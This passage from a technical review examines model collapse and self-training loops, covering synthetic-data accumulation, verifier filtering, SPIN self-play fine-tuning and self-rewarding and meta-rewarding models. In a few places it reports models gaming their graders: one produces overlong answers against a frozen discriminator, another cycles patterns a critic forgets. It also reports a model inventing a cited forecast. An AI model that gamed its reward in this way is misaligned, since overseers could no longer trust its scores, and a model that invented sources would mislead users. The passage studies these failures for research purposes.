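Estimating a single number $\mu$ shows why. The first round's data average $\mu + U_1$, where $U_1$ is sampling error. The second round's synthetic data centre on that value and average $\mu + U_1 + U_2$, where $U_2$ is new sampling error. If the new data replace the old, this average becomes the estimate, and its error has twice the variance of the first round's. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, note that statisticians had warned of this doubling before anyone used the term "model collapse". If the data accumulate, the estimate is the average of the two rounds,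 $\mu + U_1 + U_2/2$. In later rounds, the new error $U_i$ is divided by $i$, so it adds only $1/i^2$ of the first round's variance.

Part of the benefit comes from having more data in total. To separate this from the benefit of keeping the original data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a loop that discards the old data each round and generates a new synthetic set as large as the accumulated set would be. The error then grows roughly like $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which rises slowly but without limit.

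| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Error relative to the first model, calculated from the regression formulas.*

Accumulation limits the damage, but in this setting it does not improve the model. The error $U_1$ from the original data does not shrink, and the final error can be 64% higher than the first model's, so a developer would get a better model by ignoring all the synthetic data.

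The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Error rose in every model when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Error rose faster at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose likely tokens more often. This supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the loss in the *Nature* experiment. For an image model trained on faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

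### Does accumulation prevent collapse?

The regression result assumes that synthetic data is wrong only because of random error. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study synthetic data that differs systematically from real data. If a share $p$ of the training set is synthetic, then as the amount of data grows, the extra error in their linear model approaches

$$p^2 \times (\text{mismatch between synthetic and real data}).$$

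The extra error persists unless $p$ falls towards zero. With a synthetic share of 1%, it is only one ten-thousandth of what a fully synthetic set would produce, which is harmless in a small experiment. But once more data has reduced the ordinary error to about that level, adding more in the same proportions achieves little. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that a large mismatch usually harms larger models more. Once a model has more parameters than training examples, making it larger may reduce the harm but does not remove it.

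These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two groups define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for error that more data no longer reduces. A loop whose error settles at a constant level has collapsed only by the second definition.

Adding fresh real data each round can let the model keep improving. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a share $\alpha$ of each round's new data is synthetic and the rest is natural. When the learner estimates an average from all the data so far, the variance of its estimate after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ if $\alpha$ is at most one half, and in proportion to $1/t^{2(1-\alpha)}$ if $\alpha$ is higher. At 75% synthetic data, halving the variance takes four times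 as many rounds. The error has no permanent floor because the synthetic data comes from the latest model, so its mismatch with the natural data shrinks as the model improves.

Collapse is harder to avoid in classification. Amin and colleagues prove that ordinary training, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the pooled data, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. They also construct algorithms that still learn the correct rule, given unlimited computation. Collapse in this setting therefore depends on how the learner uses the data as well as on the data itself.

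Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four phenomena that researchers have called collapse: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and amplified artefacts from earlier models. Researchers have also used the word for loops that do have a judge, such as code models that review their own code and models rewarded for matching their own majority answer.

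The choice of measure affects how urgent the problem looks. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a view from earlier work that variance shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, then shows a much faster failure in image generators that train only on the previous generation's images. The distance between each generated image and its nearest training image fell almost exponentially over generations, until the models were mostly copying. The entropy of the training set, a measure of how spread out its images are, predicted this shift much better than variance did. The images had gathered into many tight clusters, while the overall range of the data stayed fairly stable.

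At larger scale, the type of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round and found that most of the benefit came from natural documents that a model had rephrased. Textbook-style text written from scratch often made results worse, even when natural data made up much of the mixture. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible. That is reasonable for a closed loop, since content missing from all the remaining data cannot come back, but a developer who has kept the original data can train a new model on it.

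### Restarting from the base model or carrying the weights forward

Repeated training can pass damage from one generation to the next through the data, the weights or both. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, separated these routes by training OPT-125m for 50 generations on synthetic continuations of about 1,000 passages of technical documentation. The real passages served as prompts, but the training sets contained no real text. In one run, every generation restarted from the same base model and trained on the latest synthetic data. In the other, each generation started from the previous generation's weights.

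To measure variety, the researchers gave the models a fixed set of prompts and used a separate, frozen model to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers. Their main measure is the logarithm of a determinant, which falls as the answers occupy less of that 384-dimensional space. It fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. Restarting therefore kept about 67% of the original spread per dimension, as a geometric average, while carrying the weights forward kept about 2%.

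The tenfold gap should be read with some caution. A second, more conservative measure fell by 142 with restarts but by only 2 with carried weights. Gu and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign of early collapse, since the second measure can miss a loss of variety when a few kinds of answer dominate. Repeated phrases also became more common in the run with carried weights. But the final model in that run had been trained for 250 passes, against five for each restarted model, so some of the gap may come from the amount of training. Either way, variety fell sharply without a judge. An experiment that compares a moving judge with a frozen one should therefore carry weights forward in both runs or in neither.

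### Adding a verifier

Selection can change the direction of the loop as well as its speed. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a linear regression in which a verifier, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example. The true parameters are $\theta^\star$, but the verifier's knowledge centres on $\theta_c$. It accepts an example $(x, y)$ if

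$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

where $r$ sets how strict the verifier is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Examples that agree with $\theta_c$ are more likely to pass, so the accepted data, and the next model with it, moves towards $\theta_c$. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier brings it there faster but does not change where it ends up.

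For example, suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's centre is 10.5. The first model estimates 9, and each round halves the estimate's distance from the verifier's centre, giving 9.75, 10.13, 10.31 and 10.41. The error falls from 1 to about 0.13 in two rounds, then rises towards 0.5. A developer who tested only the first two rounds would see only improvement. The later rise in error is ordinary degradation, as with Gao and colleagues' frozen reward models.

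The bell curve shows how the results can differ when the filter changes with the model. Suppose there are unlimited samples, so there is no sampling error, and each generation is a normal distribution fitted to the values that pass the filter. A frozen filter accepts values within one original standard deviation of the centre, while a moving filter uses the current model's standard deviation.

| Rounds | Variance left, frozen filter | Variance left, moving filter |
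|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.0004% |

Both filters make the same choices in the first round. After that, losses slow under the frozen filter because most of the model's output passes it, while the moving filter keeps rejecting the outer third of whatever variety is left. The loss down to 11% therefore counts as ordinary degradation, and the rest counts as embedded failure. The moving filter only sharpens the model, shifting probability onto outputs that were already typical of the model without adding information about the world.

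An external verifier adds information, as Yi and colleagues found with an image generator that started from 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. A separate network scored the generated images, and the top 10% for each digit became the next training set. After 40 rounds, the best model had a Fréchet inception distance (lower means closer to real images) of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. However, the strongest verifier had also trained on those 60,000 images, so filtering passed information from them to the generator. With weaker verifiers, the generator's quality plateaued early or declined.

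The same researchers fine-tuned a 135-million-parameter language model to summarise news and kept the 12.5% of its summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds. Without filtering, scores fluctuated around their starting level, so the model gained little from training on its own output but did not visibly collapse.

### When human curation backfires

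People can also act as the verifier by choosing the outputs they prefer. Earlier theory showed that a single model trained on such choices converges to the output that people reward most and loses diversity. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this result can fail to hold when two models train on each other's output.

The paper's example has a text model and an image model. Two numbers describe the text model, and users care only about raising the first. Human curation pushes these numbers in the direction $(1, -1)$, which should raise the first. But the two models also respond to each other. When these responses are included, each unit of curation moves the balance point by $(-0.5, -2.5)$, so the first number falls. The example shows that a reversal is possible, but with these values repeated retraining would not settle at the balance point, because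 one kind of disturbance grows by a factor of about 1.6 per cycle.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained two image generators, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool colours. Adding 2,000 curated images per round raised the warm model's score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting with a larger share, the same addition lowered the score because more of the curated data reflected the opposite preference. The people choosing the images kept the same tastes throughout, but the warm model was learning from both groups.

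Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) extend the analysis to larger networks in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*. A network's stability depends on how much synthetic data each model uses and on cycles in which a model's output returns to it. In a cycle of two models, if one halves a disturbance and the other multiplies it by 1.5, 75% of the disturbance remains after a full cycle, so it can die out. If the product of these factors is above 1, their guarantee of stability no longer holds. Even in a stable network, sharing synthetic data makes the models more alike, including those that started with different real data.

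## Self-play fine-tuning: human answers as the fixed standard

A loop can also use a model's output as an example of what not to write. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method of this kind, called SPIN. It needs prompts that already have good answers, in principle written by people. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts, and training makes the next version favour the human answers over the model's. The human answer in each pair is always treated as the better one, so no model has to judge them.

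Chen and colleagues describe self-play fine-tuning as a game between two versions of one model. The new version learns to tell human answers from model answers, and the previous version, called the opponent, supplies the model answers. At the end of the round, the new version becomes the opponent.

### The objective

SPIN minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \text{average of } \ell\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

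- $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the human answer and $y'$ the opponent's answer.
- $\pi_t$ is the opponent and $\pi_\theta$ the new version in training.
- $\lambda$ sets how strongly the opponent holds the new version back.

Since $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with the human answer as the preferred one, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and the previous version as the reference copy. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a fine-tuning toolkit, implements SPIN this way. In practice, DPO needs someone to compare answers, whereas SPIN can reuse a dataset collected for supervised fine-tuning.

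Each term $\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ scores how human an answer looks. Chen and colleagues show that no separate step is needed to train a model to produce answers that score highly, because the new version $\pi_\theta$ is already the model that maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the opponent $\pi_t$.

### One round with two possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. People give A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the model gives A 40% and B 60%. Drawing one answer from each source produces these pairs:

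| Human answer | Model answer | Share of pairs | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 48% | Raises A relative to B |
| B | A | 8% | Raises B relative to A |
| Same as the model's | Same as the human's | 44% | None |

Pairs that favour A outnumber those that favour B by six to one, and the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\log 6$. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of A against B rise sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1, which is the human ratio. With $\lambda = 2$, they rise by a factor of only $\sqrt{6}$ in the first round, so the model gives A 62% of the time. After a second round, it gives A 72% of the time.

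Chen and colleagues prove the general form of this update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of human answers. Each exact update therefore multiplies the remaining gap in log-odds by $1 - 1/\lambda$, and repeated updates converge only if $\lambda$ is above one half. At $\lambda = 0.1$, which Chen and colleagues used in most rounds, the odds of A would rise by a factor of $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, and the next round would swing violently the other way. Their training took small steps and made only two passes over the data per round, so it presumably stopped far short of the exact optimum.

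### Why training stops at a match

Once the model also gives A 80% of the time, 16% of pairs favour A and 16% favour B. If the two scores differ by $z$, the contribution of these pairs to the loss is proportional to $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$, which is smallest at $z = 0$. Any change to the model would raise the loss on one set of pairs more than it lowered it on the other.

The theorem generalises this. If the opponent matches the human distribution, leaving the model unchanged is a global minimum of the loss for any $\lambda$. Otherwise, for a suitable $\lambda$, some other model has a lower loss. In that sense, training stops exactly when the model's distribution equals the human one.

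The result assumes that some setting of the weights can reproduce the human distribution, and it applies to the average over all possible pairs. A real data set usually has one human answer per prompt. If that answer happens to be A, B is never the preferred answer in a pair. The model then gets the lowest loss by always answering A, so matching the whole data set exactly would mean memorising it.

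### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues from a collection called UltraChat. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues, so the model had already trained on the answers it was now learning to imitate. OpenAI's Turbo models had generated the UltraChat dialogues, so the fixed standard was a stronger model's answers rather than human ones.

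The table gives percentage scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks commonly used at the time. It shows three of them separately: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
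| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| One more pass of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

The scores are now outdated, but the comparisons are still informative. Another pass of supervised fine-tuning on the full 200,000 dialogues made the model slightly worse, while SPIN improved it with a quarter of the data. Updating the opponent also mattered, since extra passes over the first round's pairs never reached the level of the second round.

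The gains shrank from 2.66 points to 0.19, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its limit. Their settings also contributed, because they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. Under the update formula, even an exact step at $\lambda = 5$ closes only a fifth of the remaining gap.

### Later reruns and variants

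Researchers have since rerun SPIN as a baseline for their own methods, with less encouraging results. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from Mistral-7B, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from the same Zephyr model as the original experiment. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two newer models. All three papers used 50,000 UltraChat examples.

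| Starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.93 | 64.82 | 64.73 | 64.80 | 64.88 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.28 | 57.13 | 57.26 | 57.47 | 57.61 | not run |

*Average SPIN scores. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only the first two columns of any row and its later changes are comparable with each other.*

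Llama made almost all of its gains in the first round, and the two 7-billion-parameter models peaked in the third. The declines are under a point, and some of this variation may be noise. Mistral's GSM8K score, for example, rose from 32.85 to 40.26 and then fell to 34.87 in successive rounds.

The Zephyr rerun also weakens the case against supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all 200,000 examples brought the average to 42.01, higher than after any SPIN round. Fine-tuning on the same 50,000 examples as SPIN brought it to 40.65, between the scores of SPIN's second and third rounds.

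*SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* attribute the instability to a loss that goes flat. When the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, the two terms cancel and the pair provides no training signal. But this doesn't mean that any model is optimal once the two distributions match. In the two-answer example, 32% of pairs still differ at that point, and they keep the model from drifting. Sampling noise seems a more likely cause. With one answer from each source per prompt, chance determines which of two equally good answers training makes more likely.

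Both studies also found that the preferred answer becomes less likely, a weakness of DPO. In the Mistral run, the score of the reference answers fell during training, and the margin grew only because the score of the model's own answers fell faster. In the Zephyr run, nearly half of the samples had a higher score but a lower probability.

The proposed remedies change the loss or the opponents:

- *SPACE* classifies each answer separately as real or synthetic, so the reference answer's score cannot fall unnoticed. Mistral's average rose every round, to 52.43.
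- *Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds comparisons with the starting model's answers and drops the reference copy. Zephyr's average rose every round, to 43.47.
- Li and colleagues draw opponents from the last three versions and give a reference answer more weight when its probability has fallen. Llama peaked at 66.14 in the third round and slipped to 65.77 in the fourth.

SPIN's official code already used older opponents, mixing answers from the two previous versions, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) points out. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) applied SPIN to image generators.

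### The ceiling

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits how good the model can get. Always preferring the human answer works only while human answers are better. Suppose they are better in 90% of pairs at the start, so the rule mislabels 10%. Once the model has improved enough that human answers are better in only half the pairs, the rule mislabels 50%. Beyond that point, it mostly trains the model to avoid answers that are better than the human ones.

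SPIN also needs a reference answer for every prompt. This experiment used 50,000, almost four times as many as OpenAI used in InstructGPT's first stage. They were easy to get because a model had written UltraChat's answers. In a field where no stronger model exists, people would have to write them.

### Learning the style instead of the substance

The loss rewards any difference between the two sources, whether or not it has to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single feature reveals when preferred answers always come from one source and rejected answers from another. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of preferred answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, it predicts the label with accuracy

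$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 70% of reference answers use bullet points and 20% of the model's do, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time, and more data does not remove this cue.

Curci and colleagues tested DPO on answers from pairs of models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. For one 1-billion-parameter model, training on this data lowered the average score by 0.14 points, while training on answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised it by 4.80. In SPIN, the source of the rejected answers changes between rounds. As the model learns to use the bullet points, $p_r$ approaches $p_c$ and the cue disappears. Within a round, however, the pairs are fixed, so the model can still use the shortcut.

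Two studies of safety training used pairs closer to SPIN's. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to refuse by preferring human-written refusals to the model's own responses. The model gave the human refusals very low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Using refusals that the model had written when prompted to refuse did not have these effects. *More is Less* (2025) also paired preferred answers from a data set with rejected answers from the model. The resulting model was vulnerable to attacks, even when the paired answers were matched in length or format.

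One of Chen and colleagues' own examples suggests that a model can imitate only the surface features of a reference answer. The reference answer to a question about economic growth in the English town of Horsham consists of a disclaimer about lacking current data and a recommendation to check official sources. The third-round model began with a similar disclaimer, then gave a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 PwC report.

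### What the four tests show

SPIN passes the first test because the starting rule labels the data in every round. Any failure of the loop is therefore ordinary degradation, including the declines after the third round, the falling probability of reference answers and the style shortcuts. Tests 3 and 4 give the same result, since the rule's label for a given pair never changes and no rise in score can come from a change in the rule. The same symptoms in a loop whose judge does change are therefore not enough to show that training has corrupted the judge.

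Curci and colleagues found that drawing answers from more models, still without a judge, partly reduced the damage. The failure came from a fixed link between label and source, but on Test 2 alone it would look embedded, because it shrank when the labelling rule changed.

If a self-judging loop failed where SPIN succeeded on the same model and prompts, its judge would be an obvious possible cause. But the comparison would not show that changes in the judge caused the failure, because SPIN also receives outside answers that the other loop lacks.

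An experiment with a related method compares frozen and moving judges more directly. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to imitate fixed answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. A discriminator, a separate network that started from the smaller model's weights, learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the smaller model's. Its score was the smaller model's reward. When the discriminator was frozen, the smaller model began reward hacking after about 300 training steps, and its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning from the model's latest answers, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

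Freezing the discriminator caused the failure here. A discriminator that keeps training can learn that the new, overlong answers differ from GPT-5-Chat's, because GPT-5-Chat's fixed answers correct it at every step. A model that grades itself without such answers has no comparable source of correction.

Fixed answers do not rule out embedded failure when a learned judge determines the reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trained a critic to tell expert answers from a model's. In one experiment, the model appeared to exploit the critic's forgetting by cycling through patterns that the critic temporarily failed to detect. A frozen critic might have missed one of those patterns permanently, but it could not have forgotten one it had already learned to detect.

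## Self-rewarding language models: the judge is the model being trained

Self-play fine-tuning needs a reference answer for every prompt and always ranks that answer above the model's own. In contrast, Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model answers prompts that have no reference answer, grades its own attempts and trains on the grades, so the judge changes with each new version.

### Teaching the model to judge

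The experiment started from Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Training it on two sets of examples produced version 1. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The first set had 3,200 top-ranked answers for the model to copy.

The model learned to judge answers from the second set. Open Assistant records how people ranked several answers to the same prompt, but not their reasons. The researchers had a model write a short justification and a score for each answer, and kept the judgments whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. This gave 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

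An answer can earn up to five points under the judging prompt, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for correctness. The prompt's wording made a large difference. Before any training on judging, the model ranked pairs of answers the same way people had 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with an older prompt that described five levels of quality. Training on the judging examples then raised agreement with people under the newer prompt to 78.7%.

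### One round of self-rewarding

A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts in advance, so the model in training did not choose its own questions. Each round then had four steps:

1. The current version samples four answers to each prompt.
2. The same version grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. If their scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
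4. DPO trains the current version on these pairs, which produces the next version.

For example, an answer graded 5, 4 and 4 averages 4.33, and one graded 3, 2 and 4 averages 3. If the averages for the other two answers fall in between, these two become the pair. Averaging matters because the grade for the same answer varies from one attempt to the next.

Version 1 labelled 3,964 pairs to train version 2, which labelled 6,942 pairs to train version 3. An outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, labelled none of these pairs, but every 200 training steps it compared the latest answers with earlier ones, and the researchers used its judgments to decide when to stop training.

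The loop depended on both the judging examples and the paired format. Without the judging examples, the model sometimes ignored the scoring format and otherwise tended to give everything a 4, so the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs. Models trained without those examples still improved, but much less. Training the model to copy only the answers that scored 5 out of 5 didn't help, even with 11,254 of them.

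### Better answers, longer answers

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. MT-Bench is a set of conversation tasks in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of 10.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preference labels | None | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
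| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

The win rate doubled, but so did answer length, and model judges often prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and found the same upward trend. That makes it less likely that the gain only reflected GPT-4's preferences, although people can favour long answers too.

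The model improved least at mathematics. Its win rate on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions did not rise, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.6 points. The researchers attribute the weak gains to their Open Assistant prompts, few of which call for reasoning. The rubric may also have contributed, since a wrong solution can get most of the points if it is clear and thorough.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes its results as preliminary. The researchers had run three versions in a single setting, had done no safety evaluation, and did not know whether or when reward hacking would occur. They also expected the improvement to level off eventually.

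### How a judge can improve without new judging data

After version 1, the training pairs contained answers to ordinary prompts and almost nothing that resembled a judgment. The judge still improved by 3 points. Yuan and colleagues had hoped that practice at following instructions would also improve the model's grading, and they suspect it did.

In the third of the four tests, the errors became slightly rarer. This counts against the idea that a judge which shares weights with the model must get worse. The test is a fair check of that idea because every version graded the same held-out answers, which people had already ranked.

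The evidence is limited because most of the judge's ability came from the human rankings, which had added 13.6 points before the loop began. People also wrote the test answers, so the test could miss faults, such as self-preference, that appear only when the model grades its own text.

The experiment also lacks a frozen-judge control, which would be a comparable version 3 trained on labels from version 1. Version 1 was the starting judge, $J_0$, and it labelled all the pairs for version 2, so every change in that round, including the 460 extra characters per answer, would have happened with a frozen judge. Only version 3 learned from a judge that training had altered. Its answers grew by another 1,000 characters, but it also trained on 75% more pairs. The faster growth could therefore come from a more lenient judge or from further optimization against the judge's original bias.

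At least one later adaptation of the method does not update the judge. A baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model for all grading, so its results provide no evidence about a judge that changes during training.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

If the judge improves only as a side effect, it may not improve as fast as the answers it grades. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the judging directly. The model has a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same answer and decides which applies the rubric more accurately.

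They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier experiment. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. They used each answer's average score to choose pairs for DPO, much as before.

To make training data for the judge from each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The researchers then ranked the judgments from these wins with a formula like the Bradley–Terry model, and the best and worst became another DPO pair. The process used no human labels apart from those in the initial fine-tuning.

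The researchers also controlled length, because the judge preferred long answers. Instead of always taking the top-scoring answer, they took the shortest answer with a score in the range

$$\big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big],$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for the prompt and $\rho$ sets the width of the range. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, any answer that scores at least 4.2 qualifies. The rejected answer is the longest one that scores 3.8 or less. With this control, average length stayed close to 2,000 characters.

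The comparison run used self-rewarding with length control but without training on judgments. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0, with a statistical correction for length. Before any fine-tuning, the model's win rate was 22.9%.

| Round | Judge training in the Meta-Rewarding run | Win rate with judge training | Win rate without | Human agreement with judge training | Human agreement without |
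|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not yet | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | Yes | 27.9% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 32.7% | 30.4% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| 3 | No | 35.5% | 34.9% | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| 4 | No | 39.4% | 35.5% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

The final difference of 4 points is hard to attribute to judge training alone. The lead was only 0.6 points after three rounds, and most of the difference appeared in the fourth, when neither run trained the judge. The two runs also used different values of $\rho$. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, with margins of error of about 2 points each.

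An independent judge did not do better. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a larger external reward model, to choose the first round's pairs, the win rate was 24.6%, slightly below the starting point. They suggest that the reward model's own bias toward longer responses caused this.

### How the judge drifted

The researchers checked the judge's scores on a fixed set of answers from the original Llama-3 model. After two rounds of judge training, the average score for these answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The answers had not changed, so the whole increase came from changes in the judge.

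The likely cause is a bias in the meta-judge. It chose the judgment that gave the higher score in 63% of comparisons at first, and in 98% after one round of training. Each such choice became a training example that favored the more generous judgment, and DPO on these examples made generous judgments more likely.

The meta-judge developed a second bias, toward the judgment listed first. When two judgments gave the same score, it initially chose the first 48% of the time, close to chance. After one round of training, it chose the first 88% of the time. The model had not been trained to compare judgments, so this change was a side effect of training the same weights on other tasks. The researchers had tried to correct for order, but they report that the bias persisted and hindered further improvement in the third round. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds and trained only the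 answers in the last two.

DPO uses only the order of the scores for each prompt, so higher scores do not harm the loop by themselves. Adding half a point to every score would leave each best-worst pair unchanged. But scores are capped at 5, and as they crowd towards that limit, good and mediocre answers become harder to tell apart. The trained judge partly reduced this problem by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asked for whole points.

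Here the third test does detect a change that a frozen judge could not produce. It is less certain that this change harmed the model. The model's win rate kept rising while the judge's agreement with people fell back to its starting level, and the run without judge training also lost agreement after the second round. As in the original experiment, no run used the starting judge to label every round, so the results do not show how much better or worse the answers would have been with that judge.

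Later designs often have several models assess a judgment together. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reviews this work and still lists the models' shared biases as one of the main unsolved problems.

### The generation-verification gap

Self-judging can only help if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity that researchers can measure before any training takes place:

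$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = U(f \text{ after filtering by } g) - U(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the judge, and $U$ is the average true quality of the answers. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model attempts a question 100 times and gets 60 right. As a judge, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Accuracy is 75% among the kept answers and 60% among all the answers, a gap of 15 points. If the model had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many it rejected.

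The effect of further rounds depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If they are random, a second round raises accuracy to about 86%, and later rounds continue to help. But if the judge always makes the same mistake about the same answer, every answer that passed the first round passes again. Accuracy stays at 75%, and the correct answers that the judge rejects have disappeared from the model's output.

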